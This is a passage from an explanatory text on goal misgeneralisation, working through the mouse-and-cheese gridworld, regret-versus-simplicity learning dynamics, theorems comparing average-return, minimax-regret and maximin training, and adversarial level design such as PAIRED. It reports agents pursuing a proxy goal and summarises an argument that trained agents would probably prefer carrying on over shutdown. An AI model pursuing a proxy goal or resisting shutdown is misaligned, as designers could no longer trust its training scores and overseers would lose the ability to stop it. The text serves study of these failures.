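If δλ were 100 and δG were 0.01, for instance, the learner would switch after about 117,000 episodes. With a δG of 0.001, it would switch after about 1.4 million. If the two goals earned equal rewards in every training level, δG would be zero and the learner would never switch.

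This formula averages regret over starting states, which include the position of the cheese, instead of taking the worst case. A corner-seeking mouse may have a regret of almost 1 in one training maze in a thousand, but this adds only about 0.001 to its average. The simpler goal can therefore persist for longer when a smaller share of levels distinguishes it from the intended goal.

### Three phases of a learning mouse

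Real training adjusts one network by small steps, and Elliott and colleagues leave open how closely this resembles their idealised learner. They used the theory to make two testable predictions: regret should stay level for long periods and then drop suddenly, and λ should rise at each drop.

Their test used a simplified form of the cheese task from Abdel Sadek and colleagues, an open grid with no inner walls. They placed the cheese at random in a share α of the episodes and in the top-left corner in the rest. α is almost the same as the share of levels where the cheese is away from the corner, since a random placement rarely lands there. The environment has only 14,520 states, so they could calculate each policy's regret exactly, but they had to estimate λ by randomly perturbing the weights and measuring how much the regret increased.

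The agents typically passed through three phases. In the first, they moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. In the second, they took a shortest path to the top-left corner, through the cheese if possible. In the third, they took a shortest path to the cheese. With α at 0.6 and a discount factor γ of 0.98, estimates of λ over 25 training runs averaged 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. Regret fell sharply each time λ rose, as the theory predicted.

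When α was 0.7 and the discount factor γ was 0.99, agents went straight from the first phase to the third. With γ so close to 1, wandering reduces the return only slightly, so the agent gains less from taking a direct route to the corner. Where the second phase did occur, a larger α delayed it, according to a formula that Elliott and colleagues fitted to the runs. This is somewhat surprising, since random placement of the cheese strengthens the incentive to leave the first phase. Regret and incentives alone evidently don't determine when a new behaviour appears.

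After training entered the third phase, λ slowly fell while the policy stayed almost the same, which suggests that the network kept moving towards simpler ways of producing the same behaviour. The coefficient depends on the particular weights, so two networks that act alike can have different values of λ.

Elliott and colleagues warn that if training had stopped during the second phase, the agent would have headed for the corner, and a designer might have blamed poor optimisation or a lack of computing power. On their account, the simpler policy may instead be what a learner with that much experience should prefer. They suggest two similar cases but tested neither. A model that learns to imitate human ratings of text may pick up the simple rule that longer answers are better. For an agent trained in many environments, gathering resources everywhere might be simpler than learning a separate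 strategy for each.

The gridworld results provide less evidence about rare distinguishing levels, because the cheese was placed at random in 40 to 70% of episodes, far more than the one in a thousand in the mouse example. Corner-seeking was also usually temporary. The mathematics requires that no episode can earn more than the best expected return from its starting state. This holds in the gridworld because nothing in the environment is random once an episode begins. For policies that are only locally best, such as corner-seeking, the mathematics requires a further condition that one has to check case by case.

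### Does simplicity explain the wrong goal?

Calling the learned goal "simpler" explains nothing if the only evidence of its simplicity is that the agent learned it. If agents follow colour, one can say that colour is simpler because it is directly visible, but if they follow shape, one can say that shape is simpler for convolutional networks. The behaviour of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents is harder to explain this way, because finding a yellow line through the red grid seems no simpler than finding it through the green one, and chance determined which grid an agent used. Brown and Young also found that training on the same final goal can produce different preferences, depending on earlier training.

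Elliott and colleagues avoid the circularity by measuring complexity separately from the goal. Their prediction could have failed, because λ might have stayed level or fallen as regret dropped. But any learner that learns easy behaviour before difficult behaviour might produce a similar pattern. A stronger test would be to estimate λ for several possible goals beforehand and use the results to predict which goal new agents will pursue.

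Critics also doubt that λ measures the right kind of simplicity. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, a forum post about the mathematics that Elliott and colleagues later extended, argues that the theory does not explain how neural networks generalise. In the comments, both sides agreed that λ may measure something different from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. A goal that takes few words to describe can be complex for a given network, and changing the network's architecture can change λ even if the behaviour stays the same. Whether the corner is a simpler goal than the cheese may therefore depend on the network.

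Simplicity plausibly explains part of the order in which the gridworld agents learned their behaviours. For most of the other experiments, calling the learned goal simpler is closer to restating the result than explaining it, and designers can't yet use simplicity to predict which proxy an agent will learn. How visible the proxy is to the agent may also matter, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues examine this in gridworld tests described later. Their theorems leave out learning tendencies and concern only which policies would satisfy a training objective, whichever one the network finds.

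## Why maximising average return allows the wrong goal

Designers usually train an agent like the mouse by domain randomisation. They draw levels at random from a fixed distribution and adjust the policy to raise its average return over them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call this objective maximum expected value. A mouse that always goes to the corner fails only in mazes where the cheese is somewhere else. If those mazes are rare enough, the failures hardly lower its average return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' first theorem specifies how rare the mazes must be.

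### The formal setting

An environment consists of finite sets of levels, situations and actions, together with two rules. One rule gives the probability of each starting situation in a level, and the other gives the probability of each next situation after an action. The reward function is separate from the environment, so the same behaviour can have two scores, one for the intended goal R and one for the proxy goal R̃. As before, V is the expected return under R, and Ṽ is the expected return under R̃. In the theorem, both goals are normalised, so returns always lie between 0 and 1.

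The policy can see which level it is in. This suits the mouse, which sees the whole maze, and it simplifies the mathematics, because what a policy does in one level puts no constraint on what it does in another. Anyone who knew the best policy for each maze could join them into a single policy that is best in all of them. The best possible average return over a distribution Λ is therefore just the average of the best returns in its levels, and

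G(π; Λ) = max V(π′; Λ) − V(π; Λ)

where the maximum is over all policies π′. In words, a policy's average regret equals the amount by which its average return falls short of the best possible average.

### Levels that separate the two goals

A level θ is non-distinguishing if every policy that maximises Ṽ(π; θ) also maximises V(π; θ). In such a level, a perfect corner-seeker is also a perfect cheese-seeker, so training there never counts against it. A level is C-distinguishing, for some number C of at least 0, if at least one policy that maximises Ṽ(π; θ) has

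V(π; θ) < V⋆(θ) − C

In other words, an agent can pursue the proxy goal perfectly there and still fall more than C short by the intended goal.

A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly doesn't have to fall short on the true goal, which is why Abdel Sadek and colleagues call these levels "possibly" distinguishing. The proxy rewards the mouse only for its first visit to the corner, so a mouse that touches the corner and then fetches the cheese also pursues the proxy perfectly. If walls seal off the corner but not the cheese, every policy earns 0 from the proxy. Every policy is then equally good by the proxy, including one that avoids the cheese, so the maze counts as distinguishing.

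For the mouse, C can be large. On this grid the shortest path to reachable cheese never exceeds 128 steps, so the best return in such a maze is at least 0.999¹²⁷, or about 0.881. A mouse that never gets the cheese gets a return of zero. Every maze with reachable cheese outside the corner is therefore 0.88-distinguishing, and every other maze is non-distinguishing.

In other environments, some levels can fall between non-distinguishing and C-distinguishing. In the game with keys and chests, for example, a mouse that picks up unnecessary keys may lose only a little return through delay, which is too much for the level to be non-distinguishing and perhaps too little for it to be C-distinguishing. The theorem excludes such levels. It assumes that C-distinguishing levels make up a share α of the training distribution and a larger share β of the deployment distribution, and that all the rest are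 non-distinguishing. The worrying case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

### The theorem and its proof

Real training has limited time and computing power, so it rarely finds the best policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues model this with an optimisation threshold, ε. They assume that training may end with any policy whose average return on the training distribution is within ε of the best possible.

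Theorem 1 then states that if α ≤ ε, at least one of these policies

- earns the highest possible average return in deployment by the proxy goal, and
- falls more than βC short of the best possible average return in deployment by the intended goal.

The proof builds such a policy and checks it.

1. In each distinguishing level, choose behaviour that is perfect by the proxy goal and more than C short by the intended goal. The definition guarantees that some exists. In every other level, choose any behaviour that is perfect by the proxy goal. Because the policy can see the level, these choices fit together into one policy.
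2. This policy is perfect by the proxy goal in every level, so its average proxy return is the highest possible on any distribution, including the one in deployment.
3. In training, it loses nothing by the intended goal in non-distinguishing levels. In distinguishing levels it loses at most 1, because returns lie between 0 and 1. Its average loss is therefore at most α, which is no more than ε.
4. In deployment, it again loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels, but it loses more than C in each distinguishing level. These make up a share β of the total, so its average loss is more than βC.

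If training were perfect, ε would be 0 and the theorem would apply only when α is also 0, because an exactly optimal policy can't lose any return in a level that has any chance of appearing in training. When training includes distinguishing levels, the theorem therefore applies only if training is imperfect, but an ε as large as α is enough.

The third step also depends on the limit on losses. If returns could range from 0 to 100, the condition would be 100α ≤ ε, because a rare failure could then lower the average a hundred times as much. Failures barely lower the average return if they are rare and each loses a limited amount of return.

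### Five mice with good training scores

Suppose α is 0.01, ε is 0.02 and β is 1, and the best possible return is 0.9 in every level. A corner-seeking mouse that earns nothing in distinguishing levels averages 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891 in training, only 0.009 below the best. In deployment it earns 0, which is 0.9 below the best. The table compares it with four other mice.

| What the mouse does | Average loss in training | Average loss in deployment |
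|---|---|---|
| Takes a shortest path to the cheese in every maze | 0 | 0 |
| Goes to the corner in half of the distinguishing mazes and to the cheese in the rest | 0.0045 | 0.45 |
| Goes to the corner in every maze | 0.009 | 0.9 |
| Goes to the cheese in every maze, but takes ten steps too many | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Looks for the cheese in every maze, but gets lost in 2% of them | 0.018 | 0.018 |

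All five are within the threshold. The corner-seeker scores about the same in training as the mouse that wastes ten steps, and better than the mouse that gets lost. A designer choosing between the corner-seeker and the lost mouse by training score would therefore choose the corner-seeker. The corner-seeker would also pass with any ε of 0.009 or more, so α ≤ ε is sufficient here but not necessary.

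An agent can fall far short of the best possible return without doing harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that results measured against the best possible outcome cannot separate harmful agents from those that do less good than they could. They suggest comparing an agent's return with its baseline value, the return if nobody deployed it. With no mouse in the maze, nothing collects the cheese and the return is 0, so the corner-seeker does no worse than its baseline. A robot that can break things might lose the same 0.9 and end up below its baseline. A return below the baseline need not be catastrophic, since knocking over a vase is also worse than doing nothing. Marklund and colleagues therefore add a second reference point, the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want, which is typically far below the baseline.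 Theorem 1 gives only the distance from the best possible return, so judging the harm requires more information about the environment.

### How accurate training would have to be

It is also possible to work in the other direction and ask how small ε must be to limit the damage. The following bound is a derivation from the definitions of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, not one of their theorems. Let G_d be a policy's average regret on the distinguishing levels in training, and G_n its average regret on the others. Average regret equals the shortfall in average return, so a policy within the threshold satisfies

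αG_d + (1 − α)G_n ≤ ε

Regret is never negative, so the first term alone is also at most ε. Dividing by α gives

G_d ≤ ε / α

With an α of 0.01 and an ε of 0.02, the bound is 2, which doesn't help because regret cannot exceed 1. Holding average regret on distinguishing levels to 0.05 requires an ε of 0.0005 or less, at least forty times smaller than 0.02. If α were 0.001, ε would have to be 0.00005 or less.

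An ε of 0.0005 is very demanding. When the best return is 0.9, each wasted step lowers the return by about 0.0009, so a mouse that always goes to the cheese but takes one extra step per maze would miss the target. Yet a mouse that navigates perfectly could meet it while going to the corner in one out of every 18 distinguishing mazes. Ignored cheese and wasted steps matter to the objective only by how much each reduces the average return, so to get assurance about one maze in a hundred, the designer needs almost flawless navigation in the other 99.

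Even then, the bound covers only the average over the distinguishing levels in training. Suppose the 1% of distinguishing mazes is spread evenly over 100 cheese positions. Ignoring the cheese in one position lowers the average training return by 0.0001 × 0.9 = 0.00009, so a mouse could ignore it in five positions and still lose less than 0.0005. If the cheese in deployment were always in one of those five positions, the mouse would never get it.

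A more general bound allows for this. Multiply each level's regret by its probability in deployment, add up the results, and compare the sum with the same sum for training. The average loss in deployment can be at most

ε × max Λ_deploy(θ) / Λ_train(θ)

where the maximum is over all levels θ that can occur in deployment. If deployment contains only distinguishing levels, in the same proportions as in training, the ratio is 1/α and the bound is again ε/α. If deployment concentrates on a few positions of the cheese, the ratio is larger. If it includes a level that training never does, there is no bound at all.

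*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) defines a similar ratio, called the distribution mismatch coefficient. It is the largest ratio, across all situations, of how often a policy visits a situation to how often training starts there. The coefficient describes how hard it is for a learning algorithm to explore the situations that matter. In both cases, good average performance in training is weak evidence of good performance in situations that are much more common elsewhere.

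### A permitted policy is not always a likely one

Theorem 1 proves that a corner-seeker can count as good enough, not that training will produce one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they are characterising the possibility of goal misgeneralisation, not modelling inductive bias. The same reasoning would permit a mouse that runs to the bottom-right corner whenever the cheese is not in the top left. That mouse would also lose only 0.009 in training, but nobody expects training to produce it. Something besides the objective must explain why trained agents go to the top-left corner, and the obvious candidates are the tendencies of the learning process described earlier.

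A related result has the same limitation. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider training that is ambiguous between two goals, meaning that both goals have exactly the same optimal policies on every training distribution. In one example, a system learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether computer code is correct, and the labels are always right in training. Predicting the truth and predicting the engineer's label are then the same task until the system meets code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice.

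Friedl and colleagues prove that if training can produce any agent that performs optimally in training, it can produce one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. The result needs no optimisation threshold, because in this setting even an agent with a perfect training score could have the wrong goal. The conclusion follows directly from the assumption that training can produce any optimal agent, and the proof does not show how likely it is to produce one with the wrong goal.

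Maximising average return may produce the wrong goal, but claiming that it probably will requires an assumption about which goals training tends to produce. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) state one such assumption in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's actions in training were the best available, and assume that the agent learns a goal drawn uniformly at random from this set.

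Their example is an agent that can shut down or carry on in a situation it never met in training. Suppose it discounts future rewards only slightly, and that by carrying on it could reach any of n situations and keep returning to it. If a goal favours shutting down, swapping its reward for shutdown with its reward for one of the n situations produces a goal that favours carrying on, because the agent can collect the higher reward repeatedly. The new goal still fits everything the agent did in training, where neither shutdown nor that situation arose. Each goal that favours shutdown therefore has n counterparts that favour carrying on, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals compatible with training favour carrying on, which is at least 90% when n is nine.

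A uniform draw is a poor description of the mouse. If the rewards in unfamiliar mazes were arbitrary, different mice would head for different places, but in Langosco and colleagues' experiments the agents went to the corner. Krakovna and Kramar list the random draw among the simplifying assumptions they would like future work to relax.

Elliott and colleagues assume instead that the learner trades off regret against simplicity, so a permitted policy can be likely at one stage of training and unlikely at another. The corner-seeker in the table has an average regret of 0.009. In their open grid, the complexity estimates for corner-seeking and cheese-seeking differed by about 200. With these numbers, their idealised learner would favour the corner for about the first 280,000 episodes and the cheese after that, although both policies are within an ε of 0.02 throughout. This is only an illustration,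 because the complexity estimates come from training with the cheese in a random place in 60% of episodes, not 1%.

### Choosing behaviour level by level

The proof of Theorem 1 picks the mouse's behaviour separately for each maze. A neural network can't vary its behaviour so freely, because it uses the same weights in every maze. What it learns from a few distinguishing mazes may carry over to the rest, as seems to have happened in CoinRun, where moving the coin in 2% of training levels made agents much less likely to skip it. The habit of going to the corner can carry over too. So the theorem may permit some policies that no real network would learn.

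This objection is stronger against contrived policies than against the corner-seeker. "Go to the corner" is a single rule that a network can follow in every maze. In experiments described later, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that domain randomisation produces corner-seeking mice when distinguishing levels are rare.

Shared weights also affect the ε/α bound, because ε is measured against a policy that is best in every maze, and a given network may be unable to represent such a policy. If even the network's best weights fall short of that policy by 0.001 on average, further training can't bring ε below 0.001. With an α of 0.01, the bound on regret in distinguishing mazes then can't fall below 0.1.

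## Why minimax regret rules the wrong goal out in theory

A corner-seeking mouse can still get a high average return because the mazes where it fails are rare. Minimax regret depends only on the level where a policy's regret is largest, so a maze that comes up once in a million episodes counts as much as any other.

### A rule for deciding without probabilities

The idea comes from statistics. In the 1940s Abraham Wald wanted a way to make decisions when nobody can say how probable the states of the world are. *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011) describes how he came to treat such a decision as a game against Nature. The statistician chooses how to act, Nature chooses the state of the world, and the statistician plays as if Nature were trying to do the most damage. Wald thought this assumption reasonable because Nature's choice is unknown, not because he believed Nature has aims.

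In a 1951 review of Wald's work, Leonard Savage defined what the statistician should try to keep small. Let I(a, s) be the income from act a in state s. The loss is

L(a, s) = max I(a′, s) − I(a, s)

where the maximum is over all available acts a′. Savage later renamed it regret. If the act is a policy, the state is a level and the income is the expected return, it is the same quantity as G(π; θ).

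Savage distinguished this from the rule now called maximin, which uses only income and picks the act whose lowest income is highest. He thought maximin was far too pessimistic. In some problems, no amount of evidence would change the act it picks. The table compares the two rules with average return on three kinds of maze. The best possible return is 0.9 where the mouse can reach the cheese and 0 where walls seal it off.

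| What the mouse does | Cheese in the corner (98% of mazes) | Cheese elsewhere (1%) | Cheese walled off (1%) | Average return | Lowest return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.891 | 0 | 0 |
| Goes to the cheese, but takes 22 steps too many | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.871 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Goes to the corner | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.882 | 0 | 0.9 |
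| Stays where it is | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

The first mouse has the highest average return and the lowest regret, but imperfect training may not produce it. Of the other three, the corner-seeker has the highest average return, but the slow mouse has by far the lowest regret. Maximin ranks all four equally because they all earn 0 when the cheese is out of reach.

Savage soon stopped defending minimax regret. He had defended it mainly as a compromise for groups whose members disagree about probabilities, since it limits the loss that any member expects. By 1961, according to Giocoli, he considered the minimax theory of statistics a failure. In a new preface to his main book, *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972), he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of the school he had left.

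When a mouse sees the whole maze, one policy can be best in every maze at once. This mostly removes a common worry about worst-case rules, that they sacrifice a lot in likely situations to gain a little in unlikely ones. Some sacrifice remains when training is imperfect. In the table, choosing the slow mouse over the corner-seeker lowers average return by 0.011. A designer who doesn't know which mazes the mouse will face is in much the same position as Savage's group, with several plausible distributions and no agreed way to choose between them.

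### A game between an agent and an adversary

Abdel Sadek and colleagues give Nature's part to an adversary. The agent has a policy π, and the adversary picks a distribution Λ over the level space to make the agent's regret as large as possible. The minimax regret objective is

min_π max_Λ G(π; Λ)

An average never exceeds the largest number in it, so the adversary cannot do better than putting all the probability on the agent's worst level. Letting the adversary choose a distribution is still useful, because the deployment distribution is then one of its options.

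The adversary doesn't need information about the proxy goal. If the mouse always goes to the corner, the adversary maximises regret by putting the cheese elsewhere, and this remains its best choice until the mouse starts going to the cheese. If the mouse then fails to go to the cheese in some other position, the adversary's best choice is to put it there. This requires a correct reward in those mazes and the freedom to train on them, both of which Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume.

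As with average return, they assume that training only comes close to its objective. It may end with any policy whose largest regret is within ε of the smallest that any policy can achieve. Theorem 2 then states that every such policy satisfies

V(π; Λ_deploy) ≥ max V(π′; Λ_deploy) − ε

where the maximum is over all policies π′. In words, its average return in deployment is within ε of the best possible. The proof has four steps.

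1. For each level, choose behaviour that earns the best possible return there. Because the policy can see the level, these choices fit together into one policy with zero regret in every level.
2. Regret is never negative, so the smallest achievable value of the largest regret is exactly 0. A policy within ε of it has a regret of at most ε, whichever distribution the adversary picks.
3. The adversary could have picked the deployment distribution, so the policy's average regret in deployment is also at most ε.
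4. Average regret equals the amount by which average return falls short of the best possible average, so this shortfall is at most ε.

The first step depends on having a single policy for all levels. The published proof ends with the observation that each distribution has some policy with zero regret. This is not quite enough, because different distributions might need different policies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues construct the single policy in another part of the paper, and using it here completes the step.

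### What happens to the corner-seeker

When the mouse can reach the cheese and the cheese is not in the corner, sitting in the corner has a regret of at least 0.88, so corner-seeking is acceptable only if ε is at least 0.88. The minimax regret bound doesn't depend on α, the share of distinguishing levels, so an ε of 0.02 limits regret in those levels to 0.02 even if they come up once in a billion episodes. With average return, the same ε and an α of 0.01 gave a useless limit of 2.

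In the earlier example, the best possible return was always 0.9, and all five mice had average training returns within 0.02 of it. Under minimax regret with the same threshold, the corner-seeker fails, and so does the mouse that goes to the corner in only half of the distinguishing mazes, since both have a largest regret of 0.9. The mouse that wastes ten steps passes, with a regret of 0.009. The mouse that gets lost in 2% of mazes fails if it always gets lost in the same ones, because its largest regret is then 0.9. If it instead has a 2% chance of getting lost in any maze, its regret is 0.018 everywhere and it passes.

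The theorem also covers lost skills, as this last mouse shows. Its proof doesn't use the proxy goal or assume anything about how levels divide into distinguishing and non-distinguishing. The theorem therefore limits the loss from every kind of failure within the level space, including goal misgeneralisation.

Theorem 2 is also stronger in form than Theorem 1, because it covers all the policies within the threshold rather than only some of them. Its conclusion therefore holds whatever the network's inductive biases are, though those biases may still affect whether training produces a policy within the threshold.

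### The converse

Corollary 3 is the converse of Theorem 2. If a policy's return is within ε of the best possible on every distribution over the level space, the policy is also within ε of the minimax regret optimum. This is because its regret is at most ε on every distribution, so its largest regret is at most ε too. Together, the two results show that the policies within ε of the minimax regret optimum are exactly those that stay within ε of the best possible return however the distribution of levels changes.

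Abdel Sadek and colleagues conclude that minimax regret, or some refinement of it, is the right objective for anyone who wants to be sure of finding all such policies. But a designer needs only one of them, and they accept that other training methods could in principle find some. Even maximising average return would work if ε were small enough, but it would have to be extremely small. The mouse and the cheese can occupy any two of the 169 squares, and each of the other 167 is either open or a wall, which makes about 5 × 10⁵⁴ mazes. If training weighted them all equally, the average return would have to be within about 4 × 10⁻⁵⁷ of the best possible to guarantee a regret of at most 0.02 in each maze.

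### When the adversary makes mistakes

A real adversary won't always find the levels with the most regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend the theorem to imperfect adversaries in two ways.

In the first, the agent and the adversary choose at the same time, and training ends near an equilibrium, where neither can gain much by changing its choice alone. Suppose that the agent's regret on the adversary's distribution Λ is within ε of the lowest possible, which is 0. Suppose also that no other distribution would raise the agent's regret by more than δ. Then for every distribution Λ′,

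G(π; Λ′) ≤ G(π; Λ) + δ ≤ ε + δ

and the return in deployment is within ε + δ of the best possible. This is Corollary 1.

In the second case, the agent commits to a policy first and the adversary responds with a distribution on which that policy's regret is within η of its largest possible value. A policy with zero regret everywhere has zero regret on any response, so the optimum is zero, and an agent within ε of it has regret of at most ε on the adversary's response. Its regret on any other distribution is at most η higher, which gives the bound of ε + η in Corollary 2.

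In both cases the errors add. If the agent's ε is 0.02 and the adversary's δ is 0.03, the agent's return is guaranteed to be within 0.05 of the best. But δ measures regret, not the number of levels the adversary overlooks. If the mouse ignores the cheese in just one position and the adversary never tries that position, δ can be about 0.9, which makes the bound useless.

Large errors are realistic because the adversary usually has to estimate regret. *No Regrets*, a study of how existing methods choose training levels, found that the methods' regret estimates correlated with the agent's success rate, not with its actual regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect adversaries to improve as deep learning systems become more capable, since a more capable system should be better at finding levels with high regret. That seems plausible for the search itself, but if the estimate is wrong, a better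 search will just find more levels where the estimate is high.

The corollaries also don't guarantee that training reaches the equilibrium they describe. Suppose the mouse always runs to the top-left corner, and the adversary responds by always putting the cheese in the bottom right. The mouse might learn to run to the bottom right instead, and the adversary would then do best to move the cheese back to the top left. Neither habit belongs to an equilibrium with small errors, but the proofs don't rule out training that alternates between them.

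### Why the lowest return is the wrong target

Maximin is also a worst-case rule, so it might seem to offer the same protection. It asks for the policy whose return is highest on its worst distribution:

max_π min_Λ V(π; Λ)

But a single maze with the cheese walled off gives every policy a worst-case return of 0, and maximin then accepts them all.

Theorem 4 generalises this. Each level has a highest possible return. Let v be the lowest of these. No policy can guarantee more than v, so any policy that earns at least v in every level is optimal by maximin. One such policy earns exactly v wherever it can, and elsewhere the lowest return that the level allows. Its average return in deployment is the average of these amounts, however much more was possible. For the mouse, v is 0, so it can go to the corner in every maze and still be optimal by maximin. Unlike Theorem 1, this result doesn't rely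 on imperfect training or on distinguishing levels being rare.

Maximin would do much better if the mouse could reach the cheese in every maze. Then v would be at least 0.881, and a mouse that sat in the corner while the cheese lay elsewhere would fall below v. The mouse could still dawdle on its way to nearby cheese, because it would never have to beat the return available in the hardest maze. A designer could repair maximin here by removing unsolvable mazes, but in general this requires knowing the best possible return in each level. Regret makes better use of the same information by subtracting the score from that return.

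Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested maximin by modifying three algorithms that search for high-regret levels to search for low-return levels instead. They used the mazes with cheese in the corner and the game with keys and chests. The resulting agents did badly even in non-distinguishing levels, which agents trained by domain randomisation handle well.

With most training distributions, about 80% of the cheese mazes that the adversary stored for training were unsolvable because the mouse could not reach the cheese, compared with about 18% of randomly generated mazes with the cheese in the corner. The unsolvable share of stored mazes fell to about 50% as distinguishing levels became more common in the underlying distribution. Walls block a corner more easily than an interior square, and only about 7% of randomly generated distinguishing mazes were unsolvable, so the adversary had fewer unsolvable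 mazes to store.

Theorem 4 permits a mouse that is skilful but has the wrong goal, whereas these agents never became skilful. The researchers think this happened because the adversary kept choosing levels in which the agent never received any reward, so it had nothing to learn from. The experiment is therefore good evidence against maximin as a training method, but it doesn't show that maximin produces goal misgeneralisation.

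Minimax regret avoids this problem because every policy has zero regret in an impossible maze, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing one. A similar problem arises when the agent can't see the whole level and some regret is unavoidable. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) points out that the adversary may then keep choosing levels where the agent cannot reduce its regret any further.

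### How much the proof establishes

The proof of Theorem 2 is short because the objective is nearly the same as the conclusion. If a designer achieves low regret on every distribution, regret is also low on the deployment distribution. In Corollary 3, the objective and the conclusion are equivalent. The theorem is still informative, because maximin is also a worst-case objective and gives no such guarantee. But the theorem replaces the problem of choosing an objective with that of reaching a small ε, which may be just as hard.

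Both theorems use the symbol ε, but they place different requirements on training. A policy with a regret of at most 0.02 in every maze also has an average regret of at most 0.02, but a policy that meets the average bound often has a higher regret in some mazes, as the corner-seeker does. The minimax requirement is therefore stricter, and there is no reason to expect the same amount of training to reach the same ε under both objectives. It is also harder to check. Testing a mouse in a few thousand random mazes gives a good estimate of its average return, but can't establish that its regret is below 0.02 in all 5 × 10⁵⁴ mazes. If the network's best possible weights still leave a regret of 0.3 in some maze, the bound on regret becomes 0.3 + ε.

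Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents by domain randomisation for 1,500 million steps instead of the usual 200 million, in a version of the maze where the cheese usually lies on a dish and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. With an α of 0.001, the agents gradually stopped misgeneralising. With smaller values, the extra steps helped less and less, and the agents still did worse than those trained with most of the adversarial methods for 200 million steps. The adversarial methods also spend time evaluating levels, which roughly doubled the length of a training run, but running 7.5 times as many steps adds much more time than that. So in this environment, at least, minimax regret took less training to produce the right behaviour, although none of the agents came within a small ε of the optimum.

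Part of minimax regret's advantage over maximising average return may also come simply from training on mazes that the other method never sees. The adversary in Theorem 2 can choose any level in the level space, including levels that have zero probability under the fixed training distribution.

The proof still holds if the adversary can use only levels that the fixed distribution can produce. The guarantee then covers any deployment distribution made up of those levels, however rare they were in training. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) studies a comparable problem outside reinforcement learning, in which the test distribution only reweights the training data. When α is 0, no reweighting can produce a distinguishing level, so the adversary needs access to levels outside the fixed distribution. When α is small but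 positive, changing the objective matters even without that access.

In the main experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, one type of adversary could only reuse levels drawn from the same distribution that domain randomisation used. The other could also edit levels, but its edits never turned a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. Neither could help when α was 0. In separate runs where edits could create distinguishing levels, the adversary found them even when α was 0. Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that designers can often train in a very wide range of situations, using simulators or learned models of the world. The adversary is most useful when the designer hasn't noticed the proxy, because a designer who already knew which levels were distinguishing could add more of them to the fixed distribution. If half the training levels were distinguishing, an ε of 0.02 for average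 return would limit the average regret on those levels to 0.04.

The theorem also allows losses smaller than ε. If the best return is 0.9, a mouse that goes to the corner in one episode out of 45, in every distinguishing maze, has a regret of 0.02. In the game with keys and chests, a ten-step detour for an unnecessary key lowers the return from the last chest by only about 0.01, so an agent could still collect some keys it doesn't need. Whether such losses matter depends on the reward function. If breaking a vase lowers the return by only 0.01, a policy that satisfies the bound with ε = 0.02 may break one in every maze.

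Finally, a bound on return doesn't identify the agent's goal. Suppose a mouse always gets the cheese but touches the top-left corner first whenever the detour adds no more than 20 steps and leaves enough time to reach the cheese. Its regret never exceeds 0.02. It might be a cheese-seeker with an odd habit, or it might value both the corner and the cheese. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues scored their agents by the proxy goal, those with low returns on distinguishing levels tended to score highly. That supports their diagnosis of the agents that failed, but it doesn't show which goal the successful agents had.

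The ambiguity matters little inside the level space, where any remaining difference lowers the return by at most ε. Theorem 2 gives no guarantee outside that space. Every maze in the level space has exactly one piece of cheese, so the theorem does not show what the mouse would do in a maze with none.

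## How algorithms search for high-regret levels

The adversary in Theorem 2 can consider all 5 × 10⁵⁴ mazes and knows the mouse's regret in each. A real training method has to find mazes with high regret without checking them all, and usually has to score them without knowing the best possible return. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) named this kind of training unsupervised environment design (UED) in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. The designer leaves some features of the environment open, such as wall positions, and the algorithm keeps adjusting them to target the agent's current weaknesses.

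### PAIRED: a generator and a second agent

Their own method, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), trains three neural networks. The protagonist is the agent that the designer wants. The antagonist plays the same levels, and its return stands in for the best possible one. The generator builds the levels. All three start untrained, and training repeats four steps:

1. The generator builds a level piece by piece. In the maze experiments, it placed the agent, then the goal, then one obstacle at a time.
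2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play the level several times.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's highest return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. It updates the generator and the antagonist to increase this number, and the protagonist to reduce it.

At the end, the designer keeps the protagonist.

An impossible level earns the generator nothing, because both agents fail. If faster solutions earn more reward, the generator gains most from the easiest levels that the antagonist solves and the protagonist doesn't. The levels therefore tend to start simple and become harder as the protagonist improves. Dennis and colleagues tested the agents in Labyrinth, a hand-designed maze that was not used in training. PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of trials. Agents whose adversary minimised their return reached it in 10%, and agents trained with domain randomisation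 never reached it.

In principle, the generator can build any level, including arrangements that random placement would almost never produce. But it adapts only through gradual weight updates, so it lags behind the two agents, as Jiang, Dennis and colleagues point out in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021). In their car-racing game, the generator often settled on simple tracks that happened to favour the antagonist.

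Goal misgeneralisation can also make the regret estimate too low. Suppose the protagonist and the antagonist are both mice that go to the corner. If the generator puts the cheese somewhere else, both earn nothing and the estimated regret is 0, although the true regret is about 0.99. Two networks with the same design and training levels could easily learn the same proxy. But they might also learn different proxies, since Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the random seed alone can make agents' preferences differ.

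### Robust prioritised level replay: a buffer of stored levels

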